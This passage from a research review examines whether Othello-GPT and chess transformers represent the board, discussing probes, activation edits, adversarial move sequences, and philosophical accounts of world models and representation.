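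The opposing argument separates the board representation from the method that produces it. Nanda takes a world model to imply a modular design, in which many early circuits contribute to one board representation and many later circuits use it. The neuron L1N421 fits this description because it changes the board's directions for three squares without favouring any particular next move. The rule-based neurons also fit, because Singh and colleagues found that comparing their input weights with the probe's directions identified many of the same squares as the decision trees. If the local rules connected moves directly to predictions, editing the board should have had little effect. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a philosophical study, also treats Othello-GPT as a clear case of an internal model of an external state.

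A model that relies on local rules may still generalise. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an online essay, argues that neural networks generalise by combining simple local functions in ways that did not occur in training.

The contrast between heuristics and an algorithm may be misleading. Another commenter on Lin and colleagues' report points out that any fast parallel computation looks like a mass of local checks. In a circuit that adds two numbers in a few steps, each component performs a simple logical operation, and nothing in the circuit resembles the method children learn at school. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of local rules. If so, the list may be an algorithm that the network runs in parallel.

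By that standard, the half of Othello-GPT that computes the board from the moves looks different from the half that finds legal moves from the board. For legal moves, a short description (every square, direction and length) generates all 1,036 patterns, and the later neurons cover most of them, which is close to a parallel version of the actual rule. For computing the board, the only rule that researchers have traced in comparable detail is an approximation that later layers sometimes have to correct. The local rules are therefore compatible with a shared board that the network uses, but they give less reason to expect that board to be correct after unusual sequences of moves.

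The training task may also make the board representation uneven. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) studies squares whose content does not affect the next legal moves. It finds that the direct pressure to predict the next move favours representing the squares that do matter, and it attributes the representation of the other squares to two indirect causes. A disc that is irrelevant now may matter to a later prediction, and circuits the network needs for relevant squares can also process irrelevant ones.

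Lin and colleagues suspect that Othello-GPT relies on so many separate rules because it is much larger than the game requires, and that a smaller network might have to use a more general method. The network studied by He and colleagues has about a twentieth as many parameters, and the circuits in their examples are also local. But they did not test whether the network reuses the same circuit in different parts of the board.

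## Move sequences built to make the model fail

If a network computes the board with many local rules that are usually right, ordinary games may rarely expose cases where several rules fail together. Researchers have looked for such cases by comparing a network's predictions after chosen pairs of games, and by building opponents that steer it towards mistakes.

### How a high average can hide a wrong board

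The usual test checks only the network's most probable move. In the earlier Othello example, where two boards differ only in the colour of D4, Black can play B2 on either board. A network with no information about D4 could therefore predict B2 on both boards and pass the test.

Checking the whole list of predicted moves would catch this mistake but not all others. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simplified Connect-4, in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. The only rule is that nobody may play in a full column. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board, yet on a grid with 1,000 rows its next move is legal in more than 99% of states. Two boards can also allow the same next moves and differ only in what becomes legal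 later. In one pair from the paper, the shortest sequence that is legal from one board but not the other is four moves long.

If a network allows exactly the legal moves after every legal sequence, it also allows exactly the legal continuations of any length. But a nearly perfect score on legal moves does not mean that the network represents the board nearly correctly.

Errors also accumulate over a game. If 99.85% of moves are legal and the errors are independent, about one in ten 70-move games contains at least one illegal move.

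### Same board, same continuations

Vafa and colleagues therefore test whole continuations. They treat a continuation as allowed if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%, and they run two tests:

- *Compression* uses two games that reach the same board by different moves. The network should allow the same continuations after both.
- *Distinction* uses two games of equal length that reach different boards. *Recall* is the share of continuations legal only on the first board that the network also allows only after the first game. *Precision* is the share of the network's own distinctions that are correct.

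The compression test samples 30 continuations from the network after the first game in a pair, then checks every move in them after the second game. The pair fails if there is a single disagreement.

Comparing longer continuations can reveal failures that comparing only the next move misses. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on random routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. Nearly all its predicted turns were legal, and a linear probe found the current intersection 99% of the time. The network passed every compression test when they compared only the next turn, but only half of the tests when they compared full continuations.

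They then tested the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and one on random games, using 1,000 samples for each test:

| Network | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The result for the network trained on random games is strong evidence that it tracks the board, because a single error in 30 continuations would have made a pair fail the test. The test boards come from early in the game, since each had to occur in at least two of 1,000 random games, but the continuations extend well beyond that point.

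The zero for the championship network is harder to interpret. That network was trained to predict expert moves, so it may give a legal but poor move a probability close to the 1% cutoff. The order of the earlier moves could then push the probability above or below the cutoff even if the network represents the board correctly. The openings also came from random games, which are unlike the games it was trained on.

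A second experiment avoids the cutoff. Vafa and colleagues had each network play out games by choosing its most probable move, but at a set rate they replaced its choice with another legal move, a *detour*. The replacement was either random or the legal move that the network considered least probable. The table gives the share of games without an illegal move:

| Moves replaced | Championship, random | Championship, least probable | Random games, random | Random games, least probable |
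|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 70% | 99% | 98% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 97% | 99% |
| 25% | 1% | 1% | 97% | 96% |
| 50% | 1% | 0% | 99% | 97% |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about 45% of 60-move games would contain at least one. The championship network made an illegal move in 34% of games played under this condition, so one or two unexpected moves were usually enough to cause an error. Its perfect score without detours is weak evidence if every game began from the same position, because a network that always plays its top move would repeat the same game each time.

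Vafa and colleagues say that existing tests had shown the two networks performing similarly. This understates the differences Li and colleagues had already found in legal-move and probe accuracy. The new tests rank the networks in the same order as the old ones, but they show much more clearly how fragile the championship network is.

### Does a fine-tuned network generalise by the board?

A network might track the board well enough to predict moves but rely on something else when it learns a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with a method they call an *inductive bias probe*. Unlike the probes described earlier, it does not read activations. It examines how a network generalises from a few examples:

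1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1. Sequences that reach the same board get the same label.
2. Fine-tune the network, meaning continue its training, on 100 labelled sequences.
3. Record the labels that it predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original network each time.

If the network generalises by the board, it should predict the same label for two sequences $x$ and $x'$ that reach the same board, whatever the labels in that round. Its predictions for different boards should vary independently. With $\hat m_D$ for the network after fine-tuning on data set $D$, the two scores are based on

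$$\text{R-IB} = P\left(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \text{same board}\right)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\left(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \text{different boards}\right)$$

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The scores depend only on whether two boards are equal, so labeling pieces "black" or "mine" doesn't affect them.

The sequences all came from 210 ten-move openings that lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues chose them because, in a sample of ordinary games, two sequences that reach the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order. A network that merely recognised reordered lists would have scored well on such a sample. Using only these openings removes that shortcut but limits the test to the first ten moves of closely related games.

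Their 12-layer transformer had trained on 20 million Othello games, and its top move was legal 99.9% of the time. They compared it with a transformer that had not trained on Othello games before fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned both on three properties of the board, with these results:

| Measure | No earlier training | Earlier training on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Same board treated alike (R-IB) | 0.708 | 0.703 |
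| Different boards told apart (D-IB) | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Which half of the board has more black discs | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Whether Black has more discs on the edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Training the transformer to predict moves made it worse at telling different boards apart and no better at treating two move sequences that reach the same board alike. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the network was grouping boards by their legal next moves. Its D-IB score for telling boards apart was 0.458 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.625 when they had different ones. The gap was significant in all five types of network they tested.

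The network therefore generalises partly, but not only, by the set of legal next moves. If it used nothing else, its predictions for two boards with the same legal moves would always agree, and the first score would be zero. The gap may also have a simpler cause, because boards with the same legal moves are probably more alike in other ways too, and a network that generalises by overall similarity would produce the same pattern. Comparing pairs of boards that differ on the same number of squares would separate the two explanations.

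A low D-IB score is also compatible with a good representation of the board. If fine-tuning assigns a weight to the content of each square, two boards that differ by one disc will usually get the same label, even though the network is using the board. The R-IB score of about 0.70 is harder to explain this way, because a network that used only the board would always give the same label to two sequences that reach the same board. Fine-tuning evidently also drew on other information about the moves.

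The results for the three board properties suggest the opposite. Earlier training on Othello improved accuracy on all three, most of all on which colour has more discs. Vafa and colleagues argue that networks with better bias scores transfer better to such tasks, but they report the correlations without their signs. When recalculated from the published scores, the correlations match the reported sizes and are negative, largely because one untrained recurrent network has an extreme score. These experiments therefore show that the network doesn't generalise from the board alone, but they give no good reason to think that it can't use the board in new tasks.

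Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to output the board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board. They report this for Mamba networks, which are recurrent, so it may not hold for transformers.

### An opponent that provokes illegal moves

The detours disturb a game but are not designed to cause a particular mistake. Balogh and Jelasity built a stronger test for chess, which searches for move sequences that make the model choose an illegal move. A model is sound if it always chooses a legal move, even if there are legal moves it would never choose. They cite theoretical results that no learner can be sure of recovering the full set of legal sequences from examples alone, but that soundness is achievable under reasonable assumptions.

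Othello-GPT is not sound either, since it makes occasional errors even in ordinary games. It is more useful to ask how easily an opponent can cause such errors.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess transformers, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, on moves in UCI notation. They used six sets of games and four training methods. The first method was ordinary next-token prediction, and the second trained the network to spread its probability evenly over all legal next tokens. The other two were these same methods with a linear board probe trained jointly with the network.

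In each test, a program plays White and the network plays Black, always choosing its most probable reply. The program makes only legal moves. In the main attack, it tries each legal move $a$, finds the illegal reply $b$ that the network would then consider most probable, and plays the move for which that probability is highest:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} \; \max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa)$$

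Here $W(s)$ is the set of legal moves after the sequence $s$, and $M(b \mid sa)$ is the probability that the network gives to $b$ after $s$ followed by $a$. A second version of the attack maximises the total probability of illegal replies. Each test began with one of 1,000 ten-move openings from the network's own training games. For the networks trained by ordinary next-token prediction, the results were:

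| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Games failed, random opponent | Games failed, second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95.4% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 82.3% | 100% |
| 8 million by Stockfish | 99.77% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 16 million from Lichess | 99.85% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

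None of the 24 networks was sound. Across all four training methods, networks trained on the three largest sets made legal moves in 99.75% to 99.98% of ordinary positions, but the attacks often made them fail. The main attack succeeded in 97.2% of games against the network trained on 10 million random games, and in just over 38% against the Lichess network. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the study with 24 networks of another design, LLaMA, and found the same pattern.

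Choosing the least probable legal move, as in the Othello detours, was a much weaker attack. It succeeded against the network trained on 10 million random games in only 51.6% of tests, less often than random moves did. Balogh and Jelasity tested only chess networks, but their result suggests that Othello-GPT may still fail against an opponent that looks ahead for illegal replies, even though it did well on the detours.

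### What the failures have in common

Training on more games made the networks more robust, whatever the source of the games. But the networks trained on random chess games failed more often than those trained on the large human and Stockfish collections. Vafa and colleagues found the reverse in Othello.

One likely reason is that networks trained on random games spread their probability more evenly. When 30 moves are legal, such a network gives each only about 3%, so an illegal move needs little more than that to become the top choice. A network trained on human games may give one good move 40%, and if it always plays its top move, an illegal move with 20% would never appear. When Balogh and Jelasity let the Lichess network sample from its four most probable tokens, the main attack's success rose from just over 38% to 65.4%, so always playing the top move had evidently hidden many of the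 network's errors.

An illegal move also does not prove that the model's internal board is wrong. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the errors into seven types, and only moving a piece from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece clearly show a mistake about the board. The most common types included choosing a piece that can't move, for example because it can't answer a check, and breaking rules such as those on castling or jumping over pieces. The model can make such errors because its internal board is wrong or because it misapplies the rules to a correct one. The main attack produced more of these rule-related errors than the weaker attacks.

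Balogh and Jelasity also count it as an error if the network predicts that the game is over when it isn't. For most networks, most failures were illegal moves, but the network trained on 10 million random games wrongly predicted the end of the game slightly more often (50.2% of tests) than it predicted an illegal move (44.5%).

### Unfamiliar openings and long games

The Lichess network's openings came from its own training games, which may have made it look more reliable than it is. Balogh and Jelasity therefore began further tests with random legal moves by both players. The failure rates were:

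| Opening | Random opponent | Main attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | 10.7% | just over 38% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

They conclude that much of the network's apparent soundness comes from staying close to familiar games, and that it hasn't captured the general rules. The first conclusion is well supported and fits the results of Walker and Lyons, whose networks reconstructed the board less accurately in random games despite being trained on it directly. The second is less certain, because a network could apply the right rules to a board it has tracked incorrectly.

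Karvonen's explanation for weak play after random openings is that the network imitates weak players. That would not explain these failures, because Lichess does not accept illegal moves, even from weak players.

Many networks also abruptly became extremely unreliable once a test game passed 150 moves. Balogh and Jelasity had removed all longer games from the training data. They take the failure as a sign that the networks do not use an abstract representation of the board, because such a representation would not depend on the length of the game.

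The networks' design offers a simpler explanation. In GPT-2, the vectors that mark places in the move list beyond the longest training game were never used in training, so they carry no useful information and may disrupt everything the later layers compute. LLaMA encodes place with rotations that extend to longer lists, and some LLaMA networks could still make legal moves beyond move 150. These networks also showed a strong bias towards that length, so the encoding may not be the whole cause. But a sudden failure at an untrained length is weak evidence about how the network represents the board in shorter games.

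The length limit also distorts comparisons between training methods. The Lichess network trained on all legal moves failed 91.4% of its games against the random opponent, compared with 10.7% for the one trained on moves that people played. This makes it look far worse, although a higher share of its moves were legal in ordinary games (99.98%). Its test games lasted 132 moves on average after the opening, compared with 50 for the other network, which probably won or ended most games long before the limit.

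### The case against a causal board

Balogh and Jelasity also used their networks to question the evidence from probes. They conclude in their abstract, based on four findings, that the probed boards have "no causal role in next token prediction in most of the models".

In one attack, the program chose the legal move that most increased the error of a linear board probe. If the network used the board that the probe reads, misleading the probe should have led to illegal moves. The attack made the probe less accurate, but it defeated the Lichess network in only about 6% of games, fewer than random moves did.

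Second, the probe's mistakes could not explain most illegal moves. During the same attack, Balogh and Jelasity counted how many of the network's illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe decoded. For next-token networks trained on the three largest sets, the share was 14% to 19%. It was much higher for some networks trained on 500,000 games, up to 57.5%.

Third, training the probe and the network together barely helped. For the network trained on 10 million random games, joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% of squares to nearly 100%, but the main attack still succeeded in 97.6% of games. For the Lichess network, joint training reduced the failure rate after 60 random moves from 86.4% to 79.7%.

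Finally, they compared two gradients at the last layer. One gives the direction in which a small change to the activation $x$ would most increase the probe's loss $\mathcal{L}_B$, and the other does the same for the move predictor's loss $\mathcal{L}_{NT}$:

$$g_B = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_B, \qquad g_{NT} = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{NT}$$

The average cosine distance between them ranged from 0.966 to 1.000 across the 24 networks, where 1 means they are at right angles. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the activation.

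### Why these findings don't rule out a causal board

Edits succeed in Othello models and, less reliably, in Karvonen's chess networks, which supports the opposite conclusion. The two kinds of evidence conflict less than they seem to, mainly because they concern different layers.

Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where changing the represented board comes too late to produce new legal moves. Edits there had no apparent effect in Othello and almost none in chess, even in networks that responded strongly to edits in the middle layers. Nearly perpendicular gradients at the last layer are therefore to be expected whether or not the middle layers use the represented board.

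The gradients also differ because the probe's concerns which pieces stand where, while the move predictor's, for a network trained on human games, mostly concerns which of several legal moves the player chose. The two gradients could be unrelated even in a network that relies on the board to rule out illegal moves. When a probe is almost perfect, as after joint training, its loss is close to zero, and the direction of the remaining gradient depends on tiny differences in its confidence.

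The weak attack on the probe has a similar limitation. The program maximises the probe's error over all 64 squares, but a misplaced pawn on a2 may not affect Black's best reply. The network has to output only one legal move, so it can represent several squares incorrectly and still play a legal move. The moves that cause errors in a probe at the last layer may also leave an accurate board in the middle layers.

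Another reason for doubt is that Balogh and Jelasity label pieces as white or black on every turn, whereas successful edits in chess have used separate probes for each player's turns. Their Lichess probe still classified 97.0% of squares correctly, but its directions may differ from those the network uses.

Their results do count against a different inference, that a network plays reliably if a probe can read its board accurately. The jointly trained networks represented the board almost perfectly at the last layer, yet opponents could still force them into errors in most games. The network may have finished computing the board too late to use it, or may have failed to apply the rules to it. Editing experiments don't rule out such failures either, because researchers have run them mostly in ordinary positions rather than the ones these attacks produce.

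An experiment on the same 24 networks could show whether they use a representation of the board. Researchers would train probes at every layer, with separate probes for each player's turns, and then edit the activations to move or delete single pieces. They would compare the predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, using equally large edits to other pieces as a control. If edits worked in the middle layers but not at the last layer, the negative findings would be due to where Balogh and Jelasity placed their probes. If edits failed at every layer despite accurate probes, their conclusion would hold for these networks.

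A second step would be to find out why the model fails. Researchers would read the model's representation of the board from the middle layers just before an illegal move. If it was wrong, they would correct the faulty squares and check whether the model still made the illegal move. If it didn't, and equally large edits to unrelated squares didn't prevent the move, the attack had exploited an error in how the model tracks the board. If the representation was already right, or if correcting it made no difference, the fault would more probably lie in how the later layers use the board to choose moves.

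## From successful edits to the claim that the model represents the board

Successful edits are the main reason for saying that Othello-GPT represents the board. Whether they justify that claim depends on which other explanations of the model's legal moves they rule out, and on what it means for a network to represent something.

### Four explanations of legal play

A network trained on lists of moves could choose legal moves in at least four ways:

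- *Recalled sequences.* It stores training games and repeats the stored continuation.
- *Surface statistics.* It uses correlations between move tokens, such as the fact that no square appears twice.
- *Many local rules.* It combines thousands of narrow rules, each linking a few earlier moves to the next one, and keeps no common record of the board.
- *A board representation in use.* It works out the content of the squares and chooses moves from the result.

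These explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Unseen games | Probes | Edits to one square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled sequences | Errors once the game leaves the stored ones | Little better than on a random network | No change, or disorder |
| Surface statistics | Legal moves where the usual correlations hold | Occupied squares readable, owners mostly not | No change, or disorder |
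| Many local rules | Errors where several rules fail together | Some squares readable as a by-product | Scattered changes that don't match the edited board |
| Board in use | Legal moves wherever the internal board is right | Nearly all squares readable | Moves that are legal on the edited board |

Recall fails on unseen games, since Othello-GPT rarely made an illegal move even after Li and colleagues had removed a quarter of the game tree from its training data. David Freeborn, in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives a more general test for memorisation. A hypothesis $H$ compresses the data $D$ only if describing the hypothesis, plus whatever it leaves unexplained, takes fewer bits than listing the data:

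$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D)$$

A rough calculation suggests that Othello-GPT passes this test. Listing 20 million games of 60 moves, at six bits a move, takes about 900 megabytes. The network's 25 million parameters take about 100 megabytes at four bytes each. With the network's predictions, encoding each move takes only about 2.9 bits, because a legal move has a natural log probability of about −2. This adds about 430 megabytes, for a total of 530 megabytes, well below 900. But a short program containing the rules of Othello would need the same 430 megabytes for the moves and take up almost no space itself, so the network's description of the game is far from the shortest one.

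Surface statistics don't explain why linear probes can read the owner of nearly every disc, or why the predicted moves change to fit an edited board, though they may explain much of the network's legal play.

Local rules are harder to exclude because a network could also use them to compute the board, and the neuron that responds to moves at A4 helps do this. They are an alternative to a board representation only if the network uses them to predict legal moves directly from past moves. In that case, editing the network's record of one disc should not correctly change its predictions for every move that depends on that disc. A network may also combine methods, and late in the game Othello-GPT often finds the legal moves before it has computed the full board.

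### Same weights, same moves, different output

Edits show that Othello-GPT's training history is an incomplete explanation of its moves. On that explanation, training adjusted the network's weights to fit millions of games, and those weights now produce each move.

Let $x$ be the list of moves, $f_1$ the layers up to some point, and $f_2$ the layers after it. An ordinary run computes the activations $z = f_1(x)$ and then the output $f_2(z)$. In an edited run, researchers replace $z$ with $z'$, and the output is $f_2(z')$. The weights, training data and input moves are the same in both runs, so any difference in output must come from the change to the activations.

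*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) connects such experiments with James Woodward's account of causation. On this account, $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ while everything else stays fixed.

A change in output after an edit proves little by itself, because damaging a network also changes its output. A new output that matches the edited board is stronger evidence. After the moves C4, C3, E6 and C5, a successful edit that turns D4 black should make D3 improbable and B6 probable. Someone who knew only the training history and the input moves would expect D3 with or without the edit. To predict the switch to B6, they would also need to know which disc the edit changed and apply the rules of Othello to the new board.

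### Replies from a sceptic

Training explains why the weights respond to a black disc on D4 in this way, as a sceptic can point out. This is compatible with the argument, which uses the edit as evidence about what mechanism training produced.

The sceptic could also argue that the weights may store a reply for every common board. Edits that create unreachable boards are evidence against this, but weaker evidence than Freeborn suggests when he describes those boards as far from the training data. Each differs from a reachable board in only one square, so stored replies to familiar lines of discs could still explain the result.

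Another objection is that an edit may push the network into a state that it never enters in a real game. Millière and Buckner accept that the result must not be due to such a disturbance. However, an experiment that uses only natural states can't settle the question. In a real game, the moves fix the board, so the part of the activation that the probe reads always agrees with any other trace of the same disc. Researchers have to make the two disagree to find out which one the later layers use. This supports the suggestion by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg that causal tests should include activations no real input produces.

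Copying activations from another real game doesn't avoid the problem. If researchers copied the activations for every move at one layer, all later layers would compute exactly what they did for the other game, so the edit would be guaranteed to succeed and would provide no evidence about the board. A better compromise would be to copy only the part of the activation along the probe's directions for D4. That part would have a natural size, although its combination with the rest of the activation might be unnatural.

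Nanda's simplest edit, which reverses the activation's component along one direction, comes close to this, but he sometimes needed a much larger change. The objection therefore still partly applies to strong edits, but it doesn't explain why disturbed networks so often predict exactly the moves that are legal on the intended board.

The most difficult objection is that an edit may show only that a direction *can* steer the moves, not that it normally does. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe an extreme case in which one part of the activation contains a readable board and the later layers use only a different part. Successful edits exclude that case, because changing the unused part would have no effect. They don't exclude a network that usually relies on other information but responds to the board directions when researchers shift the activation far enough along them.

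Removing information would test this more directly. Millière and Buckner describe *iterative nullspace projection*, which Ravfogel and colleagues developed for language models. Researchers train a linear probe for a property, remove the part of the activation that the probe uses, and repeat with new probes. If the network then performs its task worse, it was probably using the property. In the Othello example, removing the information about D4 should disrupt the prediction of D3 but leave that of B2 almost unchanged. Singh and colleagues removed the directions for single squares, but then measured what a new probe could read instead of which moves the network chose.

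Singh and colleagues found neurons in Othello-GPT whose input weights match the probe's directions. On unedited boards, switching off the neurons for one line of discs made moves along that line less probable. This is some evidence that the model ordinarily uses its board representation, though other neurons also contribute to those moves. The evidence is weaker for chess, where an edit meant to change a pin had less effect than an equally large edit along a different direction.

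### A formal definition of a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model in terms of the network's internals, so a network that predicts perfectly may still lack one. For example, a program could predict every board in noughts and crosses by looking up move sequences in a table, but they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. Their definition requires the network to represent the current state, but not to simulate the results of possible moves.

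Their definition uses several spaces and the functions between them. For Othello-GPT, these are:

| Symbol | Meaning in Othello |
|---|---|
| $W$ | The game itself, including the discs on the board |
| $\alpha$ | Writing down the squares where players move |
| $X$ | The resulting list of moves |
| $f_1$, $Z$ | The layers up to a chosen point, and the activations there |
| $f_2$, $Y$ | The remaining layers, and the move scores |
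| $M$ | The 64 squares, each labelled mine, yours or empty |
| $\varphi_1$ | Reading the labels from the real board |
| $g$ | Reading the labels from the activations with a probe |

The activations contain a world model if

$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

In other words, looking at the board gives the same labels as writing down the moves, running the network on them and applying the probe. Both $\varphi_1$ and $g$ must be simple functions. Otherwise, researchers could choose any function of the activations as $g$ and call its output the "model".

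Further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if an equally simple function can't obtain it directly from the input. A record of which squares outside the centre are empty would fail this condition, because it is a linear function of the moves. A record of who owns each disc probably meets it, since linear probes read the board much less accurately from a network with random weights. A world model is *emergent* only if no simple function can recover it from the output. Othello-GPT meets this condition because different boards can have the same legal moves, but the networks that Walker and Lyons trained to output the board don't, because their output is the board itself.

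For a world model to be *causal*, it must also predict some aspect $A$ of the output:

$$h \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$$

In Othello, $A$ can be the set of legal moves. The function $h$ returns the moves that the network rates highly, and $\varphi_2$ returns the moves that the rules allow on the board that the probe reads. The equation holds if these two sets are the same.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call an internal model *causally complete* if it determines the network's whole output. The network trained on random games could come close to this, because its ideal scores depend only on the board. A chess network trained on human games could not, because its moves also depend on how strong the players seem to be.

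These equations need to hold only approximately. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that a network may combine a world model with unreliable shortcuts, and they cite Othello-GPT as an example. They also allow for a *local* world model, which works only for some states of the world. This would describe a network whose board representation is reliable in familiar games but not in unusual ones.

Edits made at several layers fit the definition awkwardly. The definition divides the network at one place, so that everything the later layers receive passes through $Z$. In a transformer, $Z$ consists of the activations for all the moves at one layer. The original Othello edits changed only the activation for the latest move, at several layers. These edited activations don't divide the network in two, because information about the real game can still reach later layers through the activations for earlier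 moves.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg argue that there is no real conflict. An edit is allowed to change only part of $Z$, so it can change one activation at one layer, and such edits had some effect. They treat a repeated edit as a group of these single-layer edits, each with its own division of the network. Because the group works better than a single edit, they conclude that a board representation exists at each layer, with varying accuracy.

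This argument supports the claim that each layer contains a board more strongly than the claim that the board at any one layer determines the moves. The causal equation requires the moves to follow from what the probe reads at the edited layer, and they no longer do if later layers restore the original disc. Successful edits at a single layer fit the definition more closely. In both Othello and chess, these edits work best in the middle layers.

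### Information, use and error

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing with a long philosophical tradition that explains representation through information, in the sense that smoke carries information about fire. But information alone is a low standard. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond and using the ripples to work out which word they spelled. The ripples carry information about the word, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it.

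In a 2023 paper, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed that an activation pattern represents a feature if it meets three criteria: it carries information about the feature, the network uses that information in its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the feature. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) matches each criterion with an experiment. A successful probe is evidence that the pattern carries the information. Worse performance after researchers remove the information is evidence that the network uses it, and better performance after they correct it is evidence that the pattern misrepresented the feature.

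Othello-GPT clearly meets the first criterion, and the edits are good evidence that it meets the second, even without a removal test. The third is less certain. After an edit, the network treats a white disc as black and chooses moves that may be illegal in the real game. This looks like misrepresentation, but the researchers created the error. The evidence would be stronger if the network misrepresented a square in an unedited game, played a move that was legal only on the misrepresented board, and played correctly once researchers corrected its representation of that square.

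Balogh and Jelasity's chess results offer only weak evidence of this kind, because in the networks trained on the most data, few of the illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe decoded.

Misrepresentation also requires a standard of correctness. If a direction meant whatever caused it, it could never be wrong. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, discusses one solution, which Mollo and Millière apply to language models. Training selects internal states for their effects, which gives them functions, just as natural selection gives a heart the function of pumping blood. A state is wrong when it fails to perform its function. On this view, training history is part of what makes an activation a representation, so explaining the activation by its training history no longer competes with explaining it by the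 board.

Harding includes misrepresentation as the third criterion because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither explains anything on its own, so a test for representation need not include misrepresentation. It also objects that Harding ties each representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. If the paper is right, the lack of good evidence about natural errors matters less for the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board.

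### What philosophers and critics conclude

Millière and Buckner call the Othello results "tentative evidence" that transformers can acquire world models, at least in toy domains. For language models to do the same, they argue, the training text must contain enough information, and the pressure to predict it must be strong enough to make learning a world model worthwhile. Othello fully satisfies the first condition because the moves determine the board, whereas ordinary text seldom describes a situation so completely.

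Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding: having concepts, representing the state of the world, and grasping general principles. They place Othello-GPT at the second level because its board changes during a game. They defend this against an anonymous reviewer's objection that a classifier could find jet streams in a climate model's calculations even if the model had no variable for them, yet nobody would say that the model understands jet streams.

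They give three answers: the board is linearly readable, its directions partly reproduce the layout of the squares, and edits to it change the moves. The first depends on the choice of labels. On the second, they admit that they have not tested whether the network uses the spatial layout, and that Li and colleagues found a weaker version of it even with probes trained on random linear projections of the moves. The edits are stronger evidence but don't fully answer the objection. Altering the winds that make up a jet stream would also change a climate model's forecast, but it would not show that the model understands jet streams. Edits are therefore better evidence that the network uses a board than that it understands one.

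Freeborn avoids part of this problem by using a very modest definition of understanding. He says a system understands a property if it has an adequate internal model that tracks the property without memorising it, stable links between the model and its target, and a way to derive predictions from the model. Freeborn separates the evidence that probes can read the board from the evidence that the network uses it, and concludes that Othello-GPT meets the definition. But he argues that deep learning systems typically have a "fractured" understanding, with many locally reliable parts and few general principles. Researchers have found local rules in Othello-GPT that fit this description.

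Gary Marcus, another sceptic, has stressed how badly networks can fail outside their training data. In a 2018 experiment that Freeborn describes, Marcus used only even numbers to train a small network to return the number it received. It worked on nearby even numbers but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones. Similarly, the rules that Othello-GPT applies to one part of the board may not carry over to another. The experiment is weaker evidence against the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board, because a network could track the discs correctly and still lack a single general rule for captures.

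In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) argue that the earlier Othello studies don't explain how the network encodes the board. They also argue that a board is too specific to one game and leaves out the process that generates the moves. They look instead for a *structural causal model*, which describes how each variable depends on its direct causes.

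In their account, each move is a variable, and an arrow from one move to another means that the first helped to cause the second. If Black can make a capture only because an earlier move flipped a disc, for example, an arrow should connect the two moves. With $G$ for the strengths of the arrows and $U$ for independent influences on each move, the variables $X$ satisfy

$$X = GX + U, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad X = (I - G)^{-1}U$$

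The matrix $(I-G)^{-1}$ adds up the influence of one move on another along every path of arrows. An attention matrix $A$ measures how much each position draws on earlier ones. Rohekar and colleagues divide each row of the last layer's attention matrix by its diagonal entry and treat the result as $(I-G)^{-1}$. They then use statistical independence tests to work out which arrows exist.

One study tested a network trained on real games with sequences of random legal moves. The network was more likely to choose a legal move when the tests gave a clear causal structure, and when it chose illegal moves, it also failed to capture such a structure. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the network uses the structure to choose its moves. The derivation also assumes that the vectors entering the last attention step are independent influences. This is doubtful because earlier layers have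 already mixed information between moves.

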